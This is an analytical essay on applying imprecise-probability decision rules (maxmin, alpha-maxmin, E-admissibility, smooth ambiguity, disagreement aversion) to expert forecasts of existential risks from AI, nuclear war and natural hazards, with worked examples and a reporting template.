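### Dilation

Disagreement about what a failed shutdown indicates widens the interval only if the shutdown fails. Suppose the high expert thinks the shutdown has a 50% chance of failing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if not. If it succeeds, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe falls from 3% to 1.7%. The low expert's estimate stays at 0.38%, so the interval narrows.

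In dilation, which Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed in 1993, the probability interval widens whatever one learns. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, repeat an example from Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way, from always matching it to always differing from it. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is 50%. After the first toss, whichever way it lands, that probability could be anything from 0% to 100%.

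New evidence about a catastrophic risk can widen the set of priors whatever the evidence turns out to be. For example, two experts might both put a risk at 2% and see an even chance of an international treaty. One thinks the risk will be 1% with the treaty and 3% without it. The other fears that a treaty would concentrate power in a few hands, and puts the risk at 3% with it and 1% without it. Their set of estimates contains only 2% before the negotiations end, but runs from 1% to 3% afterwards, whether or not the countries sign.

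Neither expert has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about groups whose members start with the same probability and interpret the evidence differently. It also concludes that a narrow interval does not necessarily reflect a lot of evidence. In the treaty case, the experts agreed on 2%, but they already disagreed about something that became relevant when the news arrived.

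Some theorists have looked for ways to avoid dilation, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores updating rules that can narrow the interval instead. But in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng (2017) find it just as unsettling as dilation when an interval narrows no matter what one learns, because knowledge seems to have come from nowhere.

### Time inconsistency

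Dilation can make a maxmin chooser abandon her plan. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, a person has to predict whether *Y* is 0 or 1 and loses 1 if she is wrong. She knows that *Y* is 1 with probability 2/3. She will first observe *X*, but has no idea how *X* and *Y* are related. Her best plan is to predict 1 whatever she observes, for an expected loss of 1/3. But once she has seen *X*, updating every prior leaves her with every probability from 0 to 1 that *Y* is 1. She then minimises her worst expected loss by tossing a coin, for an expected loss of 1/2. She knows in advance that she will change her mind whatever she sees.

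A government in the treaty case could face the same problem. If the measure in Example 1 costs 2.5, its action threshold is 2.5%, so the government declines it before the negotiations end. Afterwards the upper probability is 3% whatever the outcome, so the government adopts the measure. Always adopting it has an expected loss of 20.5 by both experts' original estimates, compared with 20 for never adopting it.

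Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining a bookie who chooses the worst prior in the set. If the bookie must choose before the evidence arrives, the decision maker should keep to the original plan. If he can choose afterwards, she should update every prior and choose again. The two approaches can agree if the set is rectangular. In the treaty case, a rectangular set would include a prior that gives 3% after either outcome, so the government would adopt the measure from the start.

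The version in which the bookie chooses first seems more suitable for existential risk, because the treaty's effect on the danger does not depend on when the government learns the outcome. The government should therefore decide in advance what it will do after each foreseeable result. This plan is hard to keep to, because a later government that looks only at the updated interval will see a reason to abandon it.

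### Complete ignorance and uneventful years

An interval of priors from 0% to 100% never narrows under the standard rule of updating each prior by Bayes' theorem, because priors of 0% and 100% stay the same whatever the likelihood ratio. Excluding those two endpoints does not help, because the set still contains priors arbitrarily close to them. If the evidence is a thousand times as likely without a catastrophe as with one, a prior of 99.999% falls only to about 99%, and any higher prior in the set stays above that.

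Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, responds that a model of complete ignorance is too trivial to be much use, but that a slightly narrower set can give reasonable results. Such a set may still take a great deal of evidence to revise. If it runs from one in a million to 99%, the upper probability falls below 1% only after evidence about 9,800 times as likely if no catastrophe occurs as if one does.

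This is another objection to admitting nobody's judgment, because no reassuring evidence short of proof could then lower the amount a maxmin chooser would pay for protection. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that the problem affects nearly all of a person's beliefs if their set must include every prior compatible with their evidence. To avoid it, they have to accept that their choice of priors is largely subjective. Anyone who builds a set from experts' judgments already accepts this, but under the union rule a single answer of "0% to 100%" would bring the problem back.

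Even a narrow interval may hardly move if the only evidence is that nothing has happened. Let *p* be the probability of extinction by 2100 and *e* the part of it that falls before some earlier date. If humanity is still alive on that date, the probability becomes

(p − e)/(1 − e).

Only 0.02 of the 3 percentage points in the XPT experts' medians fell before 2030. If each group's medians came from one forecaster, survival to 2030 would lower the experts' 3% only to 2.98% and leave the superforecasters' 0.38% practically unchanged. Survival to 2050 would lower the two figures to 1.9% and 0.35%. People who expect the danger to come late also expect quiet early years, so those years provide little evidence against their forecasts. Someone who gave 20% by 2030 and 25% by 2100 would have to lower the 2100 figure to 6.25% after survival to 2030.

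Long experience is also less informative if the source of danger keeps changing. In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) imagine drawing a ball in each period from a new urn of five balls, each black or white. A coin toss at the start fixes the colour of one ball in all the urns, but a new administrator chooses the other four each time and must include at least one of each colour. After many draws, an observer may be confident that the fixed ball is black, but the probability of black on the next draw could still be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If each generation of AI systems differs from the last in ways nobody understands, a safe record with earlier systems leaves similar ambiguity about the next.

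### Discarding priors that predicted badly

The standard rule keeps every prior, however badly it predicted the evidence. In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised a stricter rule, maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that gave the evidence the highest probability. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2021) illustrates the difference with an investor who consults three experts about the economy. They give probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12 that it will not grow, and she then learns that it has not. The standard rule keeps all three experts' priors, while maximum-likelihood updating keeps only the third's, although the second predicted almost as well.

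For small risks, the strict rule can change the set greatly in response to trivial evidence. Suppose both experts agree that some reassuring news is 1% more likely without a catastrophe than with one. The low expert then gave the news a very slightly higher probability than the high expert did, so the strict rule removes the high expert. The interval from 0.38% to 3% becomes a single probability of about 0.38%, and a maxmin chooser with a threshold of 1% drops the measure. Equally weak bad news would have removed the low expert instead.

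Kovach's rule and Epstein and Schneider's model both use a cut-off α between 0 and 1. A prior *P* stays if

P(evidence) ≥ α × the highest probability that any prior gave the evidence.

Setting α = 1 gives the strict rule, and setting α = 0 keeps every prior. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposes moving the whole set partway towards the best predictors, though someone still has to decide how far to move it.

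In the simplest version of Epstein and Schneider's model, the cut-off corresponds to a standard statistical test. A 5% significance level gives a cut-off of about 0.15, and a 1% level gives about 0.04. These levels are conventions, and applying them still requires other judgments, such as whether the questions being scored were independent. If the four resolved XPT questions about AI were independent, the superforecasters' ratio to the experts is 1/65, which fails at either cut-off. If the results amounted to one surprise, the ratio is about 0.4, which passes at both.

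A cut-off does allow someone to learn from complete ignorance, but perhaps too quickly. *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (Heyen, 2017) gives the example of an urn that holds one black ball, one white ball and a third ball of unknown colour. A person who starts by allowing every probability that the third ball is black draws a black ball and puts it back. With a cut-off of 0.8, her range for that probability becomes 75% to 100%. Someone who started with more information, knowing that a fair coin had decided the colour, would reach only 67% after the same draw.

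Cut-offs can also make a set and its convex hull give different maxmin decisions, when they would otherwise give the same one. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.5% and an alarmed expert puts it at 20%. The sceptic gave a 40% probability to a benchmark result that then occurred, the alarmed expert gave it 10%, and both thought it had no bearing on the risk. A cut-off of 0.5 removes the alarmed expert, leaving only the sceptic's estimate of 0.5%. But an average that gives the alarmed expert two thirds of the weight assigned the result a probability of 20%, which is half the sceptic's 40% and so just enough to stay. After updating, that average puts the risk at 7%. With a threshold of 5%, maxmin favours the measure if the set contained the averages, but not if it contained only the two experts.

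Kovach shows that permanently discarding priors can make the final set depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Epstein and Schneider instead retest every prior against all the evidence so far, so a discarded prior can return. For example, a rule might keep an expert's prior only if the probability it gave the evidence is at least 0.3 times the highest probability any expert gave. An expert who gave the first result 10% when her colleague gave it 50% fails, because the ratio is 0.2. If she then gives an independent second result 90% and her colleague again gives 50%, their probabilities for both results together are 9% and 25%. The ratio is now 0.36, so her prior returns to the set.

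For existential risk, the best default is to keep every prior and use a low cut-off only as a check. If removing the poor predictors would change the decision, the analyst should ask whether the questions they got wrong are relevant to the catastrophe.

### Updating or asking again

Formal updating holds experts to what they said before they knew the result and takes little effort, but it cannot account for details that nobody anticipated. Fresh elicitation can, but experts may follow their colleagues or be reluctant to move far from their earlier numbers. Doing both lets the analyst compare the results. If the expert who started at 3% had announced a likelihood ratio of 5 and now answers 6% instead of 13.4%, her new answer implies a ratio of only about 2. She may have found the incident less serious than she had imagined, or she may be slow to change her mind, so the analyst should ask her.

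Bayes' theorem also provides no probability for a possibility that nobody had considered. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, adds that when belief inertia is possible, a person's final beliefs can depend on whether she thought of a new possibility before or after receiving the evidence. Asking the experts again, with all the possibilities and evidence in view, keeps the order from affecting the result.

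The analyst can publish a rule with the original set. She updates formally as long as the experts gave probabilities for the evidence in advance, and rebuilds the set if any of these happens:

- The evidence reveals a route to catastrophe that the experts had not considered.
- Every expert gave less than a 5% chance to a result at least as surprising as the one that occurred. Cut-offs cannot detect this, because they only compare the experts with one another. If the panel forecasts many results, the analyst should lower the 5%, since a few surprises are then normal.
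- The decision now concerns a different event or period, or the forecasts assumed protective measures that have since changed.
- Fresh answers from a random part of the panel would lead to a different decision from the updated set.
- Five years have passed since the last elicitation.

Without such a rule, a policymaker could call for a new panel only when she dislikes the updated result. The new panel should follow the same admission rule as the old one and see the whole record. Its members will already have taken the evidence into account, so the analyst must not update their answers on it again. Counting a likelihood ratio of 5 twice would turn 3% into about 44%.

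## How far the decision depends on the construction

The measure in Example 1 costs 1 and has a threshold of 1%. At a cost of 0.1 or 10, the threshold would be 0.1% or 10%, respectively. The table applies maxmin to all three versions. The first eight rows use XPT forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. An asterisk marks the two chained estimates, which instead concern an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. That event includes permanent disempowerment without extinction.

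| Construction | Interval | Threshold 0.1% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.38% | Act | Decline | Decline |
| AI experts' median | 3% | Act | Act | Decline |
| Hull of the two medians | 0.38% to 3% | Act | Act | Decline |
| Neighbourhood of their average (neither group above 60% of the weight) | 1.4% to 2.0% | Act | Act | Decline |
| IPCC term for the superforecasters' median | 0% to 1% | Act | Tie | Decline |
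| IPCC term for the AI experts' median | 0% to 10% | Act | Act | Tie |
| All 163 individual answers | Nearly 0% to 92% | Act | Act | Act |
| Middle 90% of those answers | 0.0001% to 37% | Act | Act | Act |
| Superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's six steps, multiplied* | 0.2% | Act | Decline | Decline |
| Nine reviewers' lowest and highest answers for the six steps, multiplied* | 0.00000125% to 54% | Act | Act | Act |

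At a threshold of 0.1%, every construction favours the measure, so a government considering a measure this cheap need not settle how to build the set. At 1%, the result depends mainly on whether the set includes the AI experts' judgments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts in the tournament, which is a reason to keep both medians.

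The upper bound depends most on whether the set is built from group medians or individual answers. Adding every individual answer to the hull of the medians raises the upper probability about thirtyfold, from 3% to 92%. If the individual answers are trimmed, the increase is still twelvefold. By comparison, leaving out the AI experts divides the upper probability by eight, rounding their median to an IPCC term multiplies it by about three, and using the neighbourhood lowers it by a third. At a threshold of 10%, whether the government acts depends on the choice between medians and individual answers.

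### Varying the weight on the worst case

Suppose the analyst has settled on the hull, 0.38% to 3%, and only the decision rule is still open. The alpha-maxmin rule, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, gives weight α to an option's lowest expected utility and 1 − α to its highest. Maxmin is the case α = 1. In Example 1, the rule amounts to using a single probability, α × 3% + (1 − α) × 0.38%, and the measure passes the 1% threshold if

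α > (1 − 0.38)/(3 − 0.38) ≈ 0.24.

A decision maker would decline only if she gave more than three quarters of the weight to the best case. With a threshold of 2%, she would act only if α exceeded 0.62.

As with the bets on yellow and green chips, a person's choices alone do not show which set and which α she has. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) work out in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU* which pairs of set and α produce identical choices. For bets on this catastrophe, someone with the hull and α = 0.8 chooses exactly as a maxmin chooser would with a set from 0.90% to 2.48%. Their choices can differ once new evidence arrives. If both update every prior on evidence that is 50 times as likely with a catastrophe coming as without one, the first person acts as if the risk were 52% and the second as if it were 56%.

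Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011) found that, when the number of possible states is finite, a 2004 method of separating perceived ambiguity from the reaction to it works for this rule only if α is 0 or 1. Frick and colleagues solve the problem by also asking which comparisons the person finds uncontroversial, and requiring that these be the ones on which every prior in the set agrees. The set and α are then unique. An analyst who builds the set from expert judgments before anyone chooses is in a similar position, provided that she states α separately and doesn't narrow the set to express boldness.

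### Putting weights on the priors

Both maxmin and alpha-maxmin look only at the ends of the interval. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all the priors, but they need a weight for each. If the priors are P₁ to Pₙ, the value of an option is

V(f) = μ₁φ(E₁[u(f)]) + … + μₙφ(Eₙ[u(f)]).

The weight μ₁ is the decision maker's probability that P₁ is the right prior, and E₁ is the expectation under P₁. The function φ expresses her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is linear, the rule is ordinary expected utility with a linear pool. If φ is concave, she dislikes being unsure of the expected utility. As this aversion grows without limit, the rule approaches maxmin.

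In an earlier draft, Klibanoff and colleagues describe a manager who hears different probabilities of success from several experts and has some belief about each one's credibility. She may think there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed, yet treat that guess more cautiously than a 20% chance in a lottery.

Let the two priors be 0.38% and 3%, and let φ(x) = −e^(−0.1x), one of a family of functions that the draft derives for constant ambiguity aversion. A person with this φ is indifferent between an even chance that her expected loss is 0 or 10 and a certain expected loss of 6.2. The table compares the most she would pay for the measure with the most that someone with a linear φ would pay.

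| Weight on the AI experts' 3% | Highest cost, φ straight | Highest cost, φ curved |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 0.51 | 1.40 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1.88 |
| 25% | 1.04 | 2.48 |
| 50% | 1.69 | 2.80 |

At a cost of 1, the first person needs to give the AI experts 24% of the weight before she acts, and the second needs only 2.5%. Under maxmin the highest cost would be 3 in every row.

How much the weights limit the effect of an extreme answer depends on the curvature of φ. With a straight φ, a single answer of 92% with a weight of 1/163 adds less than 0.6 to the highest cost worth paying. With the curved φ, the same answer raises the highest cost to about 92, the same as under maxmin, because an expected loss of 920 is so large on this φ's scale that the small weight hardly matters. Anyone who uses the smooth model for extinction therefore has to choose the curvature with the size of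 the loss in mind.

The greater difficulty is justifying the weights. An analyst usually builds a set of priors because she can't defend one list of weights on the experts, but she needs such a list to use this model. She does then have to state how much of her caution comes from belief and how much from attitude, which maxmin leaves unclear.

### Permitting both options

Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under some prior in the set. With the hull and a threshold of 1%, declining the measure is best under the superforecasters' median and taking it is best under the AI experts' median, so the rule permits both. It would require the measure at any threshold below 0.38% and forbid it at any threshold above 3%.

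Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, interpret such a result as a lack of information. The rule has rejected every option it can, but that does not make the remaining options equally good. A government still has to choose one, so it needs another reason, such as one option being easier to reverse.

E-admissibility can also exclude compromises. Suppose a half-measure costs 0.6 and removes a twentieth of the risk. It is better than doing nothing only if the risk is above 1.2%, and better than the full measure only if the risk is below 0.8%. It is therefore never the best option, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality, a more lenient rule, excludes an option only if a single rival is better under every prior. No such rival exists here, so maximality allows the half-measure. Likewise, in Troffaes's coin example,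 maximality allows the safe option that maxmin selects, but E-admissibility excludes it.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that maxmin, maximality and E-admissibility all reject an option if a rival has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. But Troffaes notes that E-admissibility and maximality leave fewer options as the set of probabilities shrinks, while maxmin usually selects just one, even under complete ignorance. A government that uses E-admissibility can therefore see whether its information is good enough to decide the matter, which a maxmin verdict does not show.

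### Aversion to expert disagreement

The rules so far treat experts as agreeing about an option whenever they give it the same expected utility. Bommier, Fabre and colleagues (2022), in *Disagreement Aversion*, think this agreement can be spurious. In their example, a company's project may gain 10, gain nothing or lose 10. One expert is certain that it will gain nothing, and another thinks a gain and a loss of 10 are equally likely. Both give it an expected gain of zero, so these rules rank the project equal to doing nothing. A cautious chief executive might conclude that nobody understands the project and reject it.

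Their rule combines the experts' probabilities at each level of outcome, leaning towards the more pessimistic ones, and then calculates the expected utility. In its most cautious form, it takes for each level the highest probability that any expert gives to an outcome at least that bad. For the project, this gives a 50% chance of losing 10 (from the second expert) and no chance of a gain (from the first), so the project is worth −5.

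In Example 1 this makes no difference. Each option there has only two outcomes, so the most cautious form gives the same verdict as maxmin. It matters once there are several kinds of catastrophe. Suppose extinction would cost 1,000 and a lesser catastrophe 100. Expert A gives extinction 0.5% and the lesser catastrophe nothing, while expert B gives extinction nothing and the lesser catastrophe 5%. Each expects a loss of 5. The most cautious form of the rule combines A's 0.5% for extinction with B's 5% for losing at least 100, which gives

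900 × 0.5% + 100 × 5% = 9.5.

If a measure removes a tenth of both risks, each expert would pay up to 0.5 for it, and so would a maxmin chooser. A government using the disagreement-averse rule would pay up to 0.95, so at a price of 0.8 it would buy a measure that both of its experts reject.

Bommier and colleagues accept this breach of unanimity. They say that following a unanimous ranking is natural if one of the experts is certainly right, but that disagreement may be a sign that neither is. That is plausible for existential risk. But the rule has the same weakness as combining separate intervals freely, since both can produce a result that nobody on the panel believes.

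Their rule does avoid one odd result. In a climate example they construct, one expert is sure that the climate is moderately sensitive to greenhouse gases, and the other divides her probability between high sensitivity and none. A decision maker with ordinary ambiguity aversion cuts emissions less as she becomes more averse, whereas under their rule she cuts them more, and may cut them more than either expert would.

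### Choosing the set to fit the verdict

A critic could reasonably object that whoever builds the set chooses the verdict. At any threshold between 0.38% and 92%, an advocate of the measure can use all the individual answers from the XPT, an opponent can use the superforecasters' median, and both can say they rely on the same tournament. Choosing a decision rule gives much less freedom. With the hull fixed, moving from unanimity to maxmin raises the highest cost worth paying from 0.38 to 3, whereas changing the construction under maxmin can raise it from 0.38 to 92.

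Orthodox Bayesians have the same problem, since someone who needs only one probability can pick a number on the side of the threshold that gives the decision they want. This shows that the problem is general, but it doesn't solve it.

A better reply is that the analyst can fix the trim, the weights and her other choices in advance, as she does with the rule for admitting experts. It is too late to do this for the XPT, because its results are public, so a government that wants this safeguard needs a new panel. Even then, some rules predictably favour one verdict. For example, anyone who commits in advance to maxmin over every individual answer from a large panel can be fairly confident that the verdict will favour protection.

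For this reason the analyst should also publish the thresholds at which her result would change. In Example 1, she can list the upper probabilities from several constructions and report where they agree. For the first eight rows of the comparison, the measure is worth adopting at any threshold below 0.38% and not worth adopting at any threshold above 92%. Between those values, the answer depends on the construction. If she had ruled out individual answers in advance, this range would end at 10%. Both ranges are wide, but a government with a threshold of 0.2% would learn that the measure is worth adopting under all of these constructions.

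The threshold is open to manipulation too. Raising the assumed loss from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.1%, where every construction favours the measure. *Scientific Expertise and Risk Aggregation* (2022) models the disagreements that remain after scientists deliberate as differences in their risk assessments, in the level of risk they find acceptable, or in both. A panel's vote on the measure mixes its members' risk assessments with their views on acceptable risk. It is better to ask the experts only for probabilities, and for the decision maker to set the loss and the threshold before she sees their answers.

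### One pooled probability with a sensitivity analysis

Many analysts would average the estimates instead of constructing a set of priors, and then check how far the result depends on the weights. Weighting the two medians equally gives 1.7%, which favours the measure at a threshold of 1%. The decision changes only if the AI experts' weight falls below 24%.

This is the same 24% as for α, because a linear pool and alpha-maxmin do the same arithmetic when there are two estimates of a single risk. Equal weights correspond to α = ½, so the choice between the methods here is only about whether to give the higher estimate more than half the weight. With more experts, the arithmetic differs. For the earlier panel, in which nine experts say 0.1% and one says 20%, alpha-maxmin with α = ½ uses about 10%, while an equally weighted linear pool uses 2.1%.

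The pooled number is familiar, it uses every answer, and a single alarmed respondent can't determine it. But it also depends on how it is constructed, since pooling the two medians geometrically gives 1.1% instead of 1.7%. There is also no obviously trustworthy average to adopt. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* describes someone who normally believes whatever forecasting sites report but finds none of the aggregate forecasts of existential risk reliable, partly because there is little good data on long-range forecasters.

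A sensitivity analysis can also mislead if it varies the wrong quantities. In the second version of Example 2, expert A put the risk from the technology at 3% and the risk it would reduce at 2%, while expert B put them at 0.2% and 3.6%. The averages are 1.6% and 2.8%, which favours release. If the analyst varies one risk at a time across the experts' range, release remains better unless the technology's risk is above 2.8%, very near the top of its range, so the decision looks secure. But if she varies the weights on the experts instead, delay is better whenever A has more than 77% of the weight.

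When the verdict changes within the range of reasonable weights, the analysis shows that the decision depends on the weight but not which weight to use. Someone defending the single number can assign probabilities to the weights and average again. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the result is still 1.7%, but the probabilities assigned to the weights would also have to be justified.

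The pooled number is good enough when all reasonable weights lead to the same decision, and a set built from those weights then leads to that decision too. Otherwise, the decision depends on how much the government dislikes expert disagreement. The government should openly state this attitude, which equal weighting can hide.

### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for Example 1, using the hull of the two medians. An analyst could publish it on one page with the individual answers attached.

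| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Cost 1, loss 1,000, risk cut by a tenth |
| Action threshold, and who set it | 1%, set by the decision maker |
| Event and period | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
| Protection the forecasts assume | Unknown, possibly some regulation |
| Judgments used | Medians of XPT superforecasters and AI experts, 2022 |
| Main set | Convex hull, 0.38% to 3% |
| Rule and verdict | Maxmin: act |
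| Where the rule changes the verdict | Decline if α is below 0.24, or under unanimity |
| Upper probability under other constructions | 0.38% (superforecasters only) to 92% (all individual answers) |
| Smallest change of construction that reverses the verdict | Leaving out the AI experts |
| Choices fixed before the estimates were known | None |
| Next review | After five years, or sooner if the rule for rebuilding the set requires it |

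The entry on the smallest change deserves the most attention because it identifies the choice to argue about. Here the question is whether AI experts know something about extinction that superforecasters do not. Refining the trim or the wording of the likelihood scale would not help answer it. The entry on choices fixed in advance is a weakness that critics can fairly hold against the result.

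## Comparing risks whose probabilities are unequally uncertain

A government that divides money between hazards needs a set of priors for each, and some sets will be much wider than others. Under maxmin, a hazard with a wide set can receive more money than one with a narrow set, even if their best single estimates are equal. The analyst therefore has to find out whether the difference in width comes from the hazards or from the way she built the sets.

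### Hazards with long records

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, estimates that an asteroid about 3 km across, large enough for global devastation, hits the Earth about once every 10 million years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites one estimate of 6 million years between impacts by asteroids of at least 5 km, and another of 15 million years between impacts that would seriously disrupt photosynthesis. The first two figures are hard to reconcile, since larger asteroids should hit less often. The three estimates imply probabilities of 0.0007% to 0.0017% per century.

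A risk's probability interval can be wide even when the record is long. For supereruptions, which eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an average gap of 1.1 million years and another, from a more recent study, of 17,000 years. Willis and colleagues use about 15,000 years. The highest annual probability implied by these gaps is about 73 times the lowest.

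These are also probabilities of impacts and eruptions, not of extinction. The most severe eruption of the past 2 million years happened 74,000 years ago, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it. If a supereruption would have between a 0.01% and 1% chance of killing everyone, the upper probability of extinction from a supereruption is 7,300 times the lower one.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this step by asking how long humans have survived all natural hazards together. With a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the probability of surviving *t* years is

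e^(−μt).

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The probability of surviving that long is 10% if the annual extinction rate is 1 in 87,000, and one in a million if the rate is 1 in 14,000. Rejecting rates higher than one of these applies the cut-off rule for discarding priors that predicted badly, with a cut-off of 0.1 or one in a million. The upper probability of extinction from natural causes is then 0.12% or 0.69% per century. Even at 0.69%, maxmin would reject a measure with a threshold of 1% that protected against every natural hazard for a century.

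The method gives no lower bound because a rate of zero fits the record perfectly. An analyst who wants one could use estimates for mammal species, which imply a risk of 0.0002% to 0.018% per century, but humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals.

Only survivors can study their own record, so a long record might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the extinction rate had been very high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have developed it unusually early, and so would see a short record. In their simplest model, allowing for this bias less than doubles the upper bounds on the extinction rate. The reply fails if developing science always takes about 200,000 years, because every scientific species would then see a record at least that long. They find a fixed timetable implausible, partly because some human groups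 show modern behaviour more than 100,000 years before others.

The bound covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined, so it may not cover natural disease, which modern travel could make more dangerous. But someone who puts the annual risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have multiplied that risk by at least 14.

### Nuclear war

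The record for nuclear weapons is less than a century long. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some XPT forecasters used the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in *n* years has a yearly probability of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the upper limit is 3.9% a year, or about 95% by 2100. The record therefore rules out very little, and forecasters have to narrow the range mostly by judgment.

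The forecasters also disagreed about which events to count in the base rate. Most set it at zero because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. The median probability of a global catastrophe from nuclear weapons by 2100 was 4% among superforecasters and 8% among nuclear experts. For extinction, the medians were 0.074% and 0.55%. The institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

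A larger study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters about a less severe event. They estimated the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. The experts' median was 5%, with the middle half of answers from 1% to 18.5%. The superforecasters' median was 1%, with the middle half from 0.15% to 2.3%. The XPT superforecasters had given a higher probability, 1.83%, to a far deadlier event by 2050, so two panels of superforecasters can differ noticeably.

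Individual forecasters can differ far more. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent track records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was 4 million times the lowest.

### The widths side by side

The table adds the earlier figures for AI and biological risk.

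| Risk | Interval | Upper divided by lower | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact with global effects, per century | 0.0007% to 0.0017% | 2.5 | Published return periods |
| Supereruption, per century | 0.009% to 0.67% | 73 | Published return periods |
| Extinction from natural causes, per century | 0% to 0.12% | Unlimited | Survival record, cut-off 0.1 |
| Existential biological catastrophe, per century | 0.0055% to 2% | 360 | Models and a survey |
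| Over 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 1% to 5% | 5 | Hull of group medians |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.074% to 0.55% | 7.4 | Hull of group medians |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% to 3% | 7.9 | Hull of group medians |
| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.0007% to 4% | 5,700 | Middle 90% of individual answers |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.0001% to 37% | 370,000 | Middle 90% of individual answers |

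Whether AI risk is unusually uncertain depends on how the set of priors is constructed. Extinction from AI is hardly more uncertain than extinction from nuclear weapons when the set is built from the medians, but its ratio is about 65 times as large when the set is built from the individual answers.

The width of the intervals does not always affect how risks rank. The lower of the two AI medians, 0.38%, is above the 0.12% upper limit for natural extinction. If equal spending cuts both risks by the same fraction, spending on AI is better whichever probabilities in these two intervals are correct.

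### Two risks that centre on 1%

Suppose two catastrophes would each cause a loss of 1,000. The best single estimate of each one's probability is 1%, but the range is 0.9% to 1.1% for the narrow risk and 0.1% to 10% for the wide one. For each risk, the government can buy a measure that removes a tenth of it. The table shows the most that each measure is worth.

| Probability used | Narrow risk | Wide risk |
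|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Upper | 1.1 | 10 |

The wide risk ranks higher by about nine to one when compared by upper probability, and the narrow risk ranks higher by nine to one when compared by lower probability. The best estimates are tied, but the wide range centres on 1% only on a logarithmic scale. Its arithmetic midpoint is 5.05%, so someone who weighted the best and worst cases equally would rank the wide risk higher by about five to one.

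This ranking considers each risk separately, but a government faces all of them at once. The government should therefore apply maxmin to the total loss, using a set of joint priors that each assign a probability to every risk. If any probability in one range can be combined with any in the other, the worst expected total loss is 109.9 after spending on the narrow risk and 101 after spending on the wide one, so the ranking does not change.

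The joint set matters more when both risks have wide probability ranges. Suppose one expert gives disease a probability of 10% and war 0.1%, and another gives the reverse, so each risk ranges from 0.1% to 10%. Adding the separate worst cases gives an expected loss of 200, but each expert expects a loss of only 101. The government can spend all its money on one risk and remove a tenth of that risk, or split the money and remove a twentieth of each.

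| Spending | Expert worried about disease | Expert worried about war | Both risks at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on disease | 91 | 100.9 | 190 |
| All on war | 100.9 | 91 | 190 |
| Half on each | 95.95 | 95.95 | 190 |

The best plan under maxmin is to split the money if the set contains only the two experts' priors and their averages. But if the analyst allows every combination of their estimates, all three plans look equally good and she misses the reason to split.

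In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. If so, some forecasters rate both risks in a pair high, and adding the worst cases overstates the total much less than it would if they came from different people. The analyst can check this by calculating each forecaster's total, but she needs individual forecasts because published medians are not enough. For extinction, she should also allow for overlap, since two independent risks of 10% make a total of 19%.

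### Widths that come from the method

Three features of the construction can make one of two equally uncertain risks look more dangerous.

- **Panel size.** Suppose experts' answers on both risks follow the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1%, with about two thirds of them within a factor of three of the centre. The highest of 10 answers is typically about 5%, and the highest of 100 about 16%. The nuclear study had 110 experts, while the XPT had only 13 on nuclear questions.
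- **Verbal scale.** If official reports describe two risks of 0.1% only in words, the upper probability is 1% on the IPCC's scale and about 5% on the British one.
- **Number of steps.** If the highest value at each step is 1.85 times the lowest, and the final range centres on 1%, the upper probability is about 2.5% with three steps and 6.3% with six.

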